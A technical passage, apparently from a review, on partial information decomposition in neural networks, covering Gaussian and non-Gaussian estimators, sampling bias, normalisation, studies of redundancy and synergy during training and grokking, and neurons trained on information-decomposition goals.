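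One solution is to train networks whose activations can take only four or eight values. Because these discrete values are the network's actual states, the data-processing inequality holds. A seven-layer classifier of handwritten digits with eight levels reached 95.1% accuracy on test images. This method requires a specially trained network, so it doesn't help with an existing language model. Another solution is to add random noise to each activation, which keeps the information finite but makes it depend on the amount of noise.

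Even with discrete activations, Ehrlich and colleagues could calculate all the atoms for at most five neurons. They tried sampling five neurons from a wider layer and concluded that this was unsound, because information that needs six neurons can't appear in the sample, and information that seems to need all five may be available from one neuron outside the sample.

Combining neurons into groups and treating each group as one source works better. One summary of the decomposition is the smallest number of neurons needed to obtain a piece of information, averaged over all the information. If each group has $d$ neurons, this average is provably between the value computed from the groups and $d$ times that value. For 1,000 neurons in five groups, $d$ is 200, so the upper limit is 200 times the lower one, which is too loose to be useful.

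### A Gaussian case worked through

If the variables are jointly Gaussian, their covariances determine every mutual information:

$$I(X;Y) = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\det \Sigma_Y}{\det \Sigma_{Y|X}}.$$

Here $\Sigma_Y$ is the covariance matrix of the target and $\Sigma_{Y|X}$ is its covariance matrix once $X$ is known. If the target is a single number, both are variances.

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent with variance 1, and let $Y$ be their sum plus noise of variance 1. The variance of $Y$ is 3. Knowing one source reduces it to 2, and knowing both reduces it to 1. Each source therefore carries $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{3}{2} = 0.292$ bits about $Y$, and the pair carries $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 3 = 0.792$ bits.

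The simplest redundancy measure for Gaussian data is minimum mutual information (MMI), which defines redundancy as the smallest amount of information that any single source has about the target. It gives 0.292 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy. Because the sources are independent, the redundancy is entirely mechanistic. The three equations alone would allow any redundancy from 0 to 0.292 bits.

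BROJA gives the same answer as MMI. As with the AND gate, the minimising distribution makes the two sources identical. Here the target equals their common value plus noise of variance 2. Adam Barrett showed in 2015 that MMI and BROJA always agree for Gaussian variables when the target is a single number.

As with the cat and dog neurons, the redundancy would stay the same if the sources were identical and each kept its relationship to the target. Only the synergy would change, from 0.5 bits to zero.

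The next table shows the effect of the noise. The redundancy equals what each source carries alone.

| Noise variance | Redundancy | Joint information | Synergy | Synergy as a share of joint information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.007 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.292 | 0.792 | 0.500 | 63% |
| 0.01 | 0.496 | 3.826 | 3.329 | 87% |

Each source carries at most 0.5 bits about the target, because the other source acts as noise. The joint information grows without limit as the added noise approaches zero, and all of this further growth is synergy. In a network without noise, two units that add up to a third would therefore have infinite synergy. Any finite value comes from noise, rounding or sampling that the researcher introduced.

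### Targets with several dimensions

MMI compares only amounts of information, so it has the same weakness as the original Williams and Beer measure. *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a target that has two independent components, each with variance 1. $X_1$ records the first component with a gain of 3 and the second with a gain of 1, and $X_2$ does the reverse. Every recording has its own noise of variance 1.

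Each source carries 2.16 bits in total. Under MMI, all of this is redundant and the synergy is 1.30 bits. But the sources are most informative about different components, and BROJA gives 1 bit of redundancy, 1.16 bits unique to each source and 0.14 bits of synergy. BROJA's atoms add up across independent systems, so decomposing each component separately gives the same result.

Venkatesh and colleagues compute BROJA for Gaussian data as follows:

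1. Estimate the covariance matrix of the sources and target.
2. Hold each source's covariance with the target fixed, and let the covariance between the two sources vary.
3. Change that free part in the direction that most reduces the joint information. If the result is no longer a valid covariance matrix, replace its negative eigenvalues with zero and rescale it.
4. Repeat until the joint information stops falling. The minimum is the total of the redundant and unique parts, and the atoms follow by subtraction.

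The number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of neurons instead of exponentially. But the method only considered Gaussian distributions, and nobody had proved that a non-Gaussian one couldn't do better. Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) proved in *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* that some Gaussian is always optimal, because replacing any candidate distribution with the Gaussian that has the same covariances keeps it within the allowed set and never increases the joint information.

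Sheelo, Golan and Pakman (2026), in *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form*, then removed the search altogether. Let $\Gamma_1$ be the covariance of the target that remains once $X_1$ is known, let $\Gamma_2$ be the same for $X_2$, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $\Gamma_1^{-1}\Gamma_2$. Then

$$\text{Unq}_1 = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \max(0, \log_2\lambda_i), \qquad \text{Unq}_2 = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \max(0, -\log_2\lambda_i).$$

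Each $\lambda_i$ is the ratio of the variances that remain along one direction of the target after observing each source. In the example, a recording with a gain of 3 leaves a variance of 0.1 and one with a gain of 1 leaves 0.5, so the eigenvalues are 5 and 1/5. Each source therefore has $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 5 = 1.16$ bits of unique information. A one-dimensional target gives only one eigenvalue, so at least one source has no unique information.

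In tests with up to about a thousand dimensions, the formula was up to a thousand times faster than the earlier methods. It requires more samples than the combined dimension of the target and the larger source, because otherwise the estimated covariance matrix isn't invertible. Sheelo and colleagues recommend regularisation or fewer dimensions when there are too few samples.

### Sampling bias

A finite sample makes unrelated variables look slightly related, so estimates of mutual information tend to be too high. Treves and Panzeri, in *The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples*, calculated the bias as a series in the inverse of the sample size $N$. If a source has $R$ possible states, the target has $K$, and every combination can occur, the leading term is

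$$\frac{(R-1)(K-1)}{2N\ln 2} \text{ bits}.$$

With two neurons of eight levels each, a label with ten classes and 10,000 images, the bias in the mutual information estimate is 0.005 bits for each neuron but 0.041 bits for the pair, which has 64 states. Two neurons that carry no information about the label will therefore appear to have about 0.03 bits more synergy than redundancy. Adding a third neuron raises the joint bias to about 0.33 bits.

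Gaussian estimates of mutual information are also biased upward. For a source with $d_X$ dimensions, a target with $d_Y$ dimensions and $N$ samples, the leading term of the bias is $d_X d_Y/(2N\ln 2)$ bits. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the output of one attention head has 64 dimensions and the residual stream has 768. With 10,000 samples, a head whose output was independent of the residual stream would appear to carry more than 3.5 bits about it.

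Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, found that sampling bias is larger for synergy than for redundancy, grows rapidly with dimension, and is often at least as large as the true value. A condition can therefore appear more synergistic merely because it has fewer samples or more dimensions.

Venkatesh and colleagues correct the Gaussian estimate by calculating the bias of the joint information and assuming that the combined redundant and unique information has the same percentage of bias. In simulations with ten dimensions per variable, the corrected atoms were close to the true ones even for small samples. They call the method heuristic. It reduces synergy by the same percentage as the joint information, so it can't fully correct a bias that inflates synergy more than the other atoms.

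Lorenz and colleagues instead use resampling, which repeats the decomposition many times. The closed formula helps most here. Sheelo and colleagues applied the formula with this correction to brain scans in 14.5 minutes, while the fastest earlier method was projected to take 21 days.

### Data that are not Gaussian

Gaussian formulas can work on data that aren't Gaussian. Venkatesh and colleagues simulated Poisson spike counts, and the Gaussian estimate was close to the true BROJA values across a range of settings. But Zhao and colleagues found large errors after passing Gaussian data through invertible nonlinear functions, which change the covariances but not the true atoms. The table shows one of their tests, with sources of 100 and 60 dimensions and a two-dimensional target.

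| Method | Redundancy | Unique to $X_1$ | Unique to $X_2$ | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian formulas on the transformed data | 1.48 | 0 | 1.97 | 0.13 |
| Flow-PID | 4.34 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.25 |
| True values | 5.71 | 1.01 | 0 | 0.57 |

The Gaussian formulas assign the unique information to the wrong source. The Flow-PID estimator assigns it correctly but underestimates every nonzero atom. It trains a normalising flow, an invertible neural network, for each source and for the target, so that each transformed source is approximately jointly Gaussian with the transformed target. It then applies the Gaussian method to the transformed values.

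This transformation isn't always possible. If the target is the source with its sign flipped at random, plus some noise, the size of the source strongly predicts the size of the target, but the source and target are uncorrelated. Applying an invertible function to each number separately can't make this relationship Gaussian. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that Flow-PID is biased when the Gaussian approximation is poor, and that the error could grow with complicated features or few samples.

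Paul Liang and colleagues published two BROJA estimators in 2023 that don't assume Gaussian data. Zhao and colleagues describe the first, CVX, as treating the BROJA search as a convex optimisation problem over a table of probabilities. Because the problem is convex, a solver can't get stuck in a local optimum that isn't the global one, but the table has to be small. Two sources with 100 values each and a label with ten classes need 100,000 entries. Continuous activations must also be sorted into discrete values first.

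The second, BATCH, is meant for larger datasets. It uses neural networks to represent the joint distribution and normalises their output so that each source keeps its relationship to the target. On a synthetic dataset whose 0.56 bits of information were all synergy, BATCH and Flow-PID both underestimated the synergy and reported redundancy that wasn't there. BATCH estimated 0.15 bits of synergy and 0.11 of redundancy, and Flow-PID estimated 0.30 and 0.12.

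On real data, where the true atoms are unknown, the two approaches can differ greatly. Zhao and colleagues report that Flow-PID gives much higher total information on many datasets and present this as an advantage, because models predict those labels well. I think some of the totals are impossible. For audio and text in MUStARD, a sarcasm detection dataset, Flow-PID's atoms add up to 1.88 bits, but a yes-or-no label can't have more than 1 bit of entropy. Flow-PID assumes a continuous target, which may be part of the reason.

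Network studies often pair continuous activations with a discrete label, a case that neither the discrete nor the Gaussian methods fit exactly. Barà, Antonacci and colleagues (2024) address it in *Partial information decomposition for mixed discrete and continuous random variables*.

*Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) gives a continuous formula and a nearest-neighbour estimator for the shared-exclusions measure. Nearest-neighbour methods estimate the probability density around an observation from the distance to its closest neighbours, so they need neither bins nor a Gaussian assumption. For this measure, the relevant neighbours are the observations that are close in at least one source, because the measure is based on what an observer learns from "$X_1$ has this value or $X_2$ has that value". Distances become less informative as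 dimensions are added, so these methods suit a few low-dimensional sources better than whole layers.

### Reducing a vector to one number

Many studies avoid high-dimensional estimation by replacing each unit's output vector with a single number or a few numbers. By the data-processing inequality, a reduced source can't carry more information about the target than the original. But the individual atoms can rise as well as fall, and different reductions lose different things:

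- The norm, or length, of a vector discards its direction. If two heads both write a vector pointing one way for cats and the opposite way for dogs, they share 1 bit about the label. If the vectors always have the same length, their norms carry nothing. Some of the language-model studies discussed later use norms.
- Principal components keep the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not these have anything to do with the target. Venkatesh and colleagues kept the top ten from each brain area so that their sample was large enough for reasonable estimates.
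- A probe is a small model trained to predict the target from a unit's activations. If each unit gets its own probe, the probes keep only what each unit reveals alone. For the two inputs of an XOR, neither probe would find anything, and the 1 bit of synergy would disappear.

Dimensionality reduction can even turn redundancy into synergy. Let $A$ and $B$ be independent fair bits, with $A$ as the target. One head writes $A$ and the XOR of $A$ and $B$, and a second head writes $A$ and $B$. Each head reveals $A$, so the bit is redundant. Suppose that in both heads the second entry varies ten times as much as the first. The first principal component then keeps only the second entry, which leaves the XOR for one head and $B$ for the other. Neither entry alone reveals $A$, but together they determine it, so the bit is now entirely synergistic. The joint information is 1 bit both before and after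 the reduction, so comparing totals would not reveal the change.

### Comparing systems with different totals

In the Gaussian example, synergy's share of the total information rose from 50% to 87% when only the noise changed. Dividing each atom by the total information therefore doesn't make two networks, or two layers of one network, comparable.

Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, propose a different normalisation, NuMIT. They generate many random systems, rescale each one to have the same total information as the real system, and decompose them all. The normalised value of an atom is the fraction of these random systems in which that atom is smaller than in the real system. For example, a normalised synergy of 0.9 means that the real system has more synergy than 90% of the random ones.

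They tested it on Gaussian systems built to be mostly redundant, mostly unique or mostly synergistic. As they increased the noise a hundredfold, the ranks stayed nearly constant, while the atoms divided by the total did not. In brain recordings, total information and every raw atom were lower under three psychedelic drugs than under placebo. With a measure based on the dependencies between the variables, dividing by the total gave different results for different drugs, while the ranks showed higher synergy under all three. The correct decomposition of the brain data is unknown, so this agreement across drugs shows that the ranks are consistent but not that they are accurate.

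The ranks are unreliable for atoms at or near zero. Many random systems have atoms of exactly zero, so a tiny change in an atom's measured value can move it past all of them at once. In one test with the same measure, the rank of synergy dropped abruptly when the raw value reached zero. Under MMI, one of the two unique atoms is always zero, so its rank means little.

The random systems need the same dimensions as the real one, because average redundancy and synergy increase with the dimension of the sources. They can be random Gaussian systems or, as in a second version of the brain analysis, systems built from coefficients fitted to the real data. For a trained network, untrained copies would be another option. An atom's rank could depend on which kind is used.

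### Checks to expect in a network study

Readers of a study that reports redundancy or synergy between units should look for the following:

- A statement of what keeps the information finite, such as quantisation or added noise, and results for more than one setting of it.
- A run with the target values shuffled across inputs. The true atoms are then zero, so whatever remains is bias.
- Results from half the data. Atoms that change substantially haven't settled.
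- Atoms that add up to no more than the entropy of a discrete target.
- A test on synthetic data with known atoms, using the same number of dimensions and samples as the real analysis.
- A second redundancy measure that could disagree with the first. MMI and BROJA agree automatically for Gaussian data with a one-dimensional target, so using both adds nothing.
- At least one other way of reducing the activations, if the study reduces them.
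- The raw atoms and the total information alongside any normalised values.

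## Redundancy and synergy inside trained networks

Researchers have decomposed the information in the hidden units of image classifiers, generative networks, reinforcement-learning agents and networks that do modular arithmetic. They often expect networks to learn redundant information early in training and synergistic information later. The evidence is mixed, and the studies are hard to compare because they use different sources, targets and measures.

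### Specialisation in a generative network

In *The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models*, Tax, Mediano and Shanahan (2017) studied restricted Boltzmann machines, an older kind of generative network with one visible and one hidden layer. They trained the networks to model the joint distribution of handwritten digits and their labels. Each hidden unit switches on or off at random, with a probability that depends on the input, so the information it carries is finite without binning or added noise.

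They trained 100 networks with 20 hidden units each and saved copies during training. In each copy, they used Williams and Beer's $I_{\min}$ to decompose the information that pairs of hidden units carried about the label, then averaged the atoms over pairs. To correct for sampling bias, they repeated the calculation on shuffled data and subtracted the average result.

Redundancy was the largest atom in a short first phase. Unique information then overtook it, which Tax and colleagues interpret as neurons specialising. Synergy rose steadily through both phases. The mutual information between hidden units also rose quickly, peaked partway through training and fell back almost to zero. Soon after the peak, about half the units began to lose information about the label, although the network's error kept falling. Tax and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suggest that the units were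 stuck in local minima or had come to depend on synergy with other units.

The BROJA measure and Ince's common change in surprisal gave the same qualitative pattern. This is reassuring because $I_{\min}$ can count different information as redundant when the target has many values, and the label has ten.

Across fully trained networks with 20 to 500 hidden units, the error fell from about 20% to about 5% as network size increased, but each unit carried less information about the label. Unique information made up a growing share of the information in a pair of units, even though its absolute amount shrank.

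The unique share can grow with layer width even if neurons do not specialise more. If a layer of 20 neurons consists of ten pairs of exact duplicates, each pair carrying different information, then everything in the layer is redundant, but only 10 of the 190 possible pairs of neurons are duplicates. In a layer of 500 neurons with the same structure, only 250 of 124,750 pairs are duplicates. An average over pairs would show almost no redundancy in either layer, and less in the wider one.

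Tax and colleagues measured the synergy of groups of up to 12 neurons as a share of the group's information. The network size at which this share peaked increased with group size. Studying only pairs of neurons in a wide network may therefore miss most of the synergy.

### How many neurons an observer must read

Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, the published version of their 2022 paper on quantised networks, avoid the problem with pairs by decomposing the information in a whole layer. Their summary measure, representational complexity, is the average number of neurons an observer has to read at once to obtain a piece of information about the label. If $m(\alpha)$ is the size of the smallest group of neurons in $\alpha$, so that $m$ is 1 for {3}{12} and 2 for {12}{13}, then

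$$C = \frac{1}{I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y)}\sum_\alpha \Pi(\alpha)\,m(\alpha).$$

If no atom is negative, $C$ ranges from 1, when all the information is available from individual neurons, to $n$, when it is available only from the whole layer. For two neurons, $C$ is 1 plus the fraction of the joint information that is synergistic.

The value of $C$ depends on the redundancy measure. For the two-bit copy, BROJA gives $C = 1$, $I_{\min}$ gives 1.5, and shared exclusions, which Ehrlich and colleagues use, gives 1.21. For an XOR of two bits, BROJA and $I_{\min}$ give the maximum of 2, but shared exclusions gives 1.42 because it assigns the inputs negative redundancy. This distortion is smaller when neurons have more levels. Ehrlich and colleagues report 1.89 for two eight-level neurons whose thresholded values form an XOR.

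Their digit classifier has three successive layers of five neurons. In 20 training runs, $C$ fell during training and was lower in later layers. The network's output has one neuron per digit, a code with $C = 1$, so the hidden layers might simply be approaching the form that the output requires. To check this, the researchers trained a version with a binary output code, whose $C$ is 1.46. The hidden layers' $C$ rose briefly after about ten epochs (passes through the training data) and then fell. It ended below 1.46, so the layers weren't just converging on the output code.

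Two further tests gave similar results. In a convolutional network that classified small colour photographs from the CIFAR10 dataset, $C$ stayed level until about epoch 10 and then fell almost to 1 in the last small layers. $C$ also fell in a ten-neuron layer of the digit classifier, where the researchers grouped the neurons into five pairs.

Ehrlich and colleagues also trained the digit network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. Complexity peaked around epoch 200, as training accuracy rose, and then fell on the training images but stayed much higher on test images with shuffled labels. In networks trained on correct labels, complexity was also higher on test images late in training, but the gap was smaller. They suggest that this could help with the study of overfitting, but they draw no firm conclusion.

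Kyle Reing and colleagues had earlier split the information by group size using only ordinary entropies. On the digit network, their measure fell only in the first epochs and showed no consistent order across layers. Ehrlich and colleagues count the steady decline of their own measure in its favour, partly because it fits the intuition that networks simplify their representations. This is weak evidence, since whether networks simplify their representations is the question under study.

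A low $C$ also doesn't distinguish redundant from unique information. Five neurons that all copy the label have $C = 1$, and so does a layer in which only one neuron carries it. Ehrlich and colleagues propose a companion average that counts the alternative ways an observer can obtain each piece of information, but they don't report it for their networks.

### Networks that learn several tasks

In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024) varied what networks had to learn and measured how the networks' information atoms changed. Most of the networks have two hidden layers of ten neurons. The sources are pairs of neurons in one layer, and the target is the joint state of the next layer. They used both $I_{\min}$ and MMI, and repeated the simplest experiments with twice as many neurons.

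Those experiments used two logic tasks. In COPY, the network reproduces the first of two input bits, and in XOR it must combine both. Some of the networks were trained with dropout, which switches off a random subset of neurons at each training step. Dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers on both tasks. This makes sense because a network can't rely on a neuron that may be missing.

Proca and colleagues then ranked each neuron in the trained networks by its average synergy with the others in its layer and set the outputs of the most or least synergistic neurons to zero, one after another. Removing the most synergistic neurons hurt performance more, especially on XOR. After training with dropout, COPY networks kept working until they had lost more than half their neurons, but XOR networks still degraded quickly when they lost synergistic neurons.

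The ranking may partly reflect how much information of any kind a neuron carries. Under both measures, a neuron that never changes its output has no synergy with any other, so the least synergistic group includes any dead neurons, whose removal wouldn't hurt performance. Proca and colleagues suggest that synergistic neurons may simply carry more information together, that the task may require integration, or that synergy may be fragile, but their experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

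Next, they trained reinforcement-learning agents in a simulated 3D arena. The barriers around an agent encoded bits, and the agent had to move forward or backward according to their XOR. Synergy rose significantly when agents moved from a two-bit to a three-bit XOR, even though they never fully learned the harder task. It didn't rise significantly when agents trained on a series of two-bit tasks on longer platforms, although they learned all of those. Adding tasks therefore didn't significantly raise synergy unless there was another input to combine.

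In the last experiments, Proca and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which carry a state from one time step to the next, on pairs of tasks, either one after the other or mixed. In each task, the network had to decide which of two stimuli was stronger, using one of two input channels, or modalities. When the two tasks used different modalities, mixed training gave higher accuracy and higher synergy than sequential training, in which networks partly forgot the first task. When both tasks used the same modality, the training order made little difference. In mixed training, pairs that used different modalities also produced more synergy than pairs that used the same one ($p<0.0001$).

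The redundancy measures complicate the interpretation. Suppose one neuron carries a bit for one task, another carries an independent bit for the other task, and the target records both. This is the two-bit copy again, for which $I_{\min}$ and MMI give redundancy and synergy, while BROJA gives only unique information. Proca and colleagues associate synergy with neurons that serve both tasks and unique information with neurons that specialise in one, but their two measures can't distinguish these cases when the target has several parts. Some of the extra synergy could come from networks that hold two modalities in separate neurons. Agreement between the two measures doesn't rule this out, because both make the same error.

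### Stability on corrupted images

The dropout results suggest that redundancy protects a network against damage. *Interpreting Performance of Deep Neural Networks with Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) examines whether redundancy also accompanies stable accuracy on degraded images. The study compares six convolutional networks: AlexNet, VGG16, Inception V3, ResNet50, DenseNet121 and MobileNet V2. It samples pairs of neurons from each network's last pooling layer, sorts their activations on clean images into ten bins, and decomposes the information each pair carries about the true label. The test images come from CIFAR10 and 100 classes of ImageNet, with eight kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, at four levels of severity.

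Networks with a higher redundant share of information on clean images had accuracy that varied less across the corruptions. On both datasets, the order of the six networks by redundancy was exactly the reverse of their order by variability (rank correlation −1). Accuracy tended to vary more in networks with a higher synergistic share, but this relationship was less consistent. Networks with a higher unique share were generally more accurate on clean and mildly corrupted images.

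The study calls its redundancy measure $I_{\min}$, but the formula is MMI. Under MMI, the unique information in a pair is the difference between the amounts of information the two neurons carry individually. The link between unique information and accuracy therefore only relates accuracy to how unequal those amounts are, and doesn't show that the neurons specialise in different features.

Sampling bias, which tends to inflate synergy, may also matter, and the study describes no correction for it. With ten bins per neuron and 100 classes, the probability table for a pair of neurons has 10,000 cells, but the standard ImageNet validation set has only 5,000 images for 100 classes. The problem is much smaller for CIFAR10, which has 10,000 test images and a table of 1,000 cells. The ranking by redundancy was perfect there too.

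The small number of networks weakens the evidence. A perfect ranking in either direction would occur by chance only 1 time in 360, but the study used the same six architectures for both datasets, and they also differ in depth, width and accuracy. ResNet50 and DenseNet121 were among the more redundant networks, which the study attributes to connections that let later layers reuse earlier features. Any other advantage of those two architectures would produce the same correlation. A stronger test would vary redundancy within one architecture, for example with dropout, and measure accuracy on corrupted images.

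### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but performs poorly on new examples until much later, when its test accuracy rises suddenly. The standard example is modular addition, in which a network takes two numbers $a$ and $b$ and must output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by a prime.

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, trained a small network with 250 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97. At each stage of training, they proceeded as follows:

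1. They clustered the 250 neurons into ten groups with similar activations.
2. They computed the O-information of every combination of groups, after a transformation that lets Gaussian formulas apply.
3. They took the most negative value as the network's synergy and the most positive as its redundancy.
4. They rescaled both to run from 0 to 1 for plotting.

With weak weight decay (a penalty on large weights), they saw five phases. Redundancy started high and synergy low. Redundancy then fell rapidly as synergy rose, after which both fell. In the fourth phase both rose again. In the last phase, test accuracy and redundancy rose while synergy fell. With stronger weight decay, the network went straight from the first rise in synergy to the final phase, and the delay before generalisation was shorter.

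Networks that later grokked showed an early peak in synergy. Networks with too much weight decay had lower synergy and never grokked. Clauw and colleagues say they need more models and statistical tests before calling the peak a predictor. They also trained the most synergistic groups of neurons in isolation. With strong weight decay, these groups grokked in fewer epochs than the full network, but the remaining neurons did not perform very differently, so the evidence that synergy causes generalisation is weak.

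The synergy and redundancy curves come from different groups of neurons, each selected from nearly a thousand combinations, so they are not parts of one total. Each curve also has its own scale, so synergy can overtake redundancy on the plot without being larger. The O-information here is computed without a target variable, so it doesn't measure how much information the neurons carry about the sum.

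Riedl and Rosas conjecture that grokking is a transition from redundancy to synergy. In their account, redundant and unique information give a network strong gradients early in training, while a synergistic target gives it almost none because no single input is informative. In modular addition, for example, neither $a$ nor $b$ alone gives any information about the sum, but together they determine all 6.6 bits of it. Riedl and Rosas predict an abrupt shift to synergy when the network generalises, and they cite Clauw and colleagues as partial support.

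In that study, synergy rose before the network generalised but fell while test accuracy was rising, which doesn't match the prediction well. The conjecture also combines two different decompositions, one over the inputs and one over the hidden neurons. The synergy between $a$ and $b$ about the sum is a property of the task, so it stays the same throughout training. Hidden neurons that have already combined $a$ and $b$ could each carry part of the answer alone, so successful learning might well reduce the synergy between those neurons.

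*Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (2025) also uses O-information, but with the opposite expectation. It applies the measure to three scores that the classifier produces during training, to track a move from disordered, synergistic regimes to structured, redundant ones. With only three variables, O-information is the same as interaction information, so a value near zero could result from large amounts of redundancy and synergy cancelling out.

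### Whether redundancy comes first

The table sets the five main studies side by side.

| Study | Sources | Target | Measure | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax and colleagues | pairs of hidden units | label | $I_{\min}$ | redundancy dominates early, then unique information; synergy rises throughout |
| Ehrlich and colleagues | all neurons in a small layer | label | shared exclusions | an observer needs fewer neurons at once as training goes on |
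| Proca and colleagues | mostly pairs of neurons | next layer | $I_{\min}$, MMI | synergy rises when tasks need more inputs or modalities; dropout raises redundancy |
| *Interpreting Performance of Deep Neural Networks with Partial Information Decomposition* | pairs of neurons | label | MMI | redundant networks have steadier accuracy |
| Clauw and colleagues | groups of neurons | none | O-information | redundancy is high at first, synergy peaks, then redundancy rises again |

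Only the early part of Clauw and colleagues' curves clearly shows redundancy coming before synergy. Ehrlich and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with the share of information that needs several neurons shrinking during training. Tax and colleagues found a shift from redundant to unique information. The robustness study compares finished networks, and Proca and colleagues mostly compare networks or tasks, so neither tests the order within one training run.

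The results of Tax and Ehrlich can both be right. Synergy can increase in bits while its share of the total information falls, because the total also grows. Synergy measured in pairs can also differ from synergy measured across a whole layer, since a single neuron elsewhere in the layer may carry information that a pair carries only jointly. Ehrlich and colleagues point out that pairwise measurements miss the higher-order interactions that are common early in training.

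In the one study that tried quite different definitions of redundancy, by Tax and colleagues, changing the measure made little difference. The choice of target probably matters more. Suppose two hidden units each start out with one of two independent input bits, and both end up with the XOR of those bits, which is the label. With the label as target, BROJA gives 1 bit of synergy at the start and 1 bit of redundancy at the end. With the input as target, it gives 2 bits of unique information at the start and 1 bit of redundancy at the end. In an analysis without a target, the units would start out independent and end up as copies of each other, and their O-information would be zero throughout.

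A wide layer could also look more synergistic than a narrow one even if training had no effect on either. *Statistical Dark Matter* (2026) finds that synergy is prevalent in large systems and that the expected O-information changes in proportion to the number of variables. Combination size could have the same effect in searches like that of Clauw and colleagues, which compare combinations of three groups with combinations of ten. Running the same search on an untrained network of the same width would show how much of a synergy peak comes from learning.

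## Neurons trained on information-decomposition goals

In the studies so far, researchers train a network in the usual way and measure the atoms afterwards. PID can also supply the training objective, so that each neuron adjusts its weights to make its output carry the kinds of information a researcher has chosen, such as information that two of its inputs provide redundantly. Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues call such neurons infomorphic in *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning* (2023).

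Most networks learn by backpropagation, which measures the error at the output and works backwards to find how each weight contributed to it. This gives the direction in which to adjust each weight, but it doesn't specify what any single neuron should compute. An infomorphic neuron has its own explicit goal and learns only from signals that reach it.

### From classical goals to PID goals

The target of the decomposition is now the neuron's own output $Y$, and the sources are its classes of input. The simplest version has two classes, a feedforward input $F$ that carries the data and a context $C$ that guides how the neuron processes it. The context can be the correct label, which many of the earlier studies used as the target.

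According to Makkeh and colleagues, Jim Kay built goals of this kind in 1994 from classical information theory. He put adjustable weights on the interaction information, on the two conditional mutual informations, and on the randomness in the output that the inputs don't explain. With weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ on the first three, the information part of the goal is

$$a(\text{Red}-\text{Syn}) + b(\text{Unq}_F+\text{Syn}) + c(\text{Unq}_C+\text{Syn}).$$

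Synergy therefore always has the weight $b+c-a$. A researcher who wants to reward redundancy alone would set $a=1$ and $b=c=0$, but this also penalises synergy just as strongly. In 2017 Michael Wibral and colleagues proposed giving each atom its own weight:

$$G = \Gamma_{\text{red}}\text{Red} + \Gamma_F\text{Unq}_F + \Gamma_C\text{Unq}_C + \Gamma_{\text{syn}}\text{Syn} + \Gamma_{\text{res}}H(Y|F,C).$$

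Makkeh and colleagues turned this into a working learning rule.

### How an infomorphic neuron learns

The design loosely follows the pyramidal cells described earlier, with their separate basal and apical inputs. The neuron outputs +1 or −1 and learns in five steps:

1. It adds up each class of input separately, using adjustable weights. This gives two numbers, $F$ and $C$.
2. An activation function $A(F,C)$ combines them, and a sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability $\theta$ of outputting +1. For classification, $A = F\,(0.5+\sigma(2FC))$. The context can strengthen or weaken the response to $F$, but when $C$ is zero, $A$ is simply $F$.
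3. After a batch of inputs, it sorts the values of $F$ and $C$ into bins and counts how often each combination occurred.
4. These counts and the firing probabilities together give the atoms, and so the value of $G$.
5. It moves each weight in the direction that increases $G$.

The update for a feedforward weight is a learning rate times the batch average of

$$f(F,C)\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial F}\,x,$$

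where $x$ is the input on that connection. The factor $f$ depends on the goal weights and on how often the neuron fires overall, for a given $F$, for a given $C$, and when either value occurs. The neuron needs nothing from other layers to calculate these. The factor also contains $\theta(1-\theta)$, which is largest when the neuron is equally likely to fire or not, so inputs that produce the most random responses have extra influence on learning.

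Because the neuron's output is a random choice between two values, the information is finite without added noise. The neuron's formula gives the firing probability for each bin, so only the distribution of inputs has to be estimated by counting.

The fifth step requires a redundancy measure that changes smoothly with the firing probabilities. Makkeh and colleagues use shared exclusions, the measure based on what all the sources rule out, because its derivative has an exact formula. BROJA would need a separate minimisation each time it is evaluated, and Ince's measure can change abruptly. MMI is easy to compute, but its derivative depends only on whichever source is least informative at that moment.

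### A supervised goal, weight by weight

Makkeh and colleagues used a single layer of ten neurons to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Each neuron received all 784 pixels as feedforward input and one element of the label as context, indicating whether the image showed the neuron's assigned digit. The main goal was redundancy, since a classifier should learn to extract information that the image and the label both provide.

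The redundancy weight was 1, the weights on the two unique atoms and synergy were 0.1, and the weight on unexplained randomness was 0. The goal is therefore equal to

$$G = 0.1\,I(Y;F,C) + 0.9\,\text{Red}.$$

The small weights mildly reward a neuron for carrying any information at all. Makkeh and colleagues found that this made learning more stable, because it kept neurons from always giving the same output. With a weight of zero, the unexplained randomness adds nothing to the score, so a neuron that fires at random scores no better than one whose output never changes.

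In a simplified case, one image in ten shows the neuron's digit and the feedforward input has only two values. The table shows how the terms balance, in bits, for three possible outputs.

| Output | Information from image | Information from label | Redundancy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly matches the digit | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Reports an unrelated feature present in half the images | 1 | 0 | 0.153 | 0.238 |
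| Never changes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

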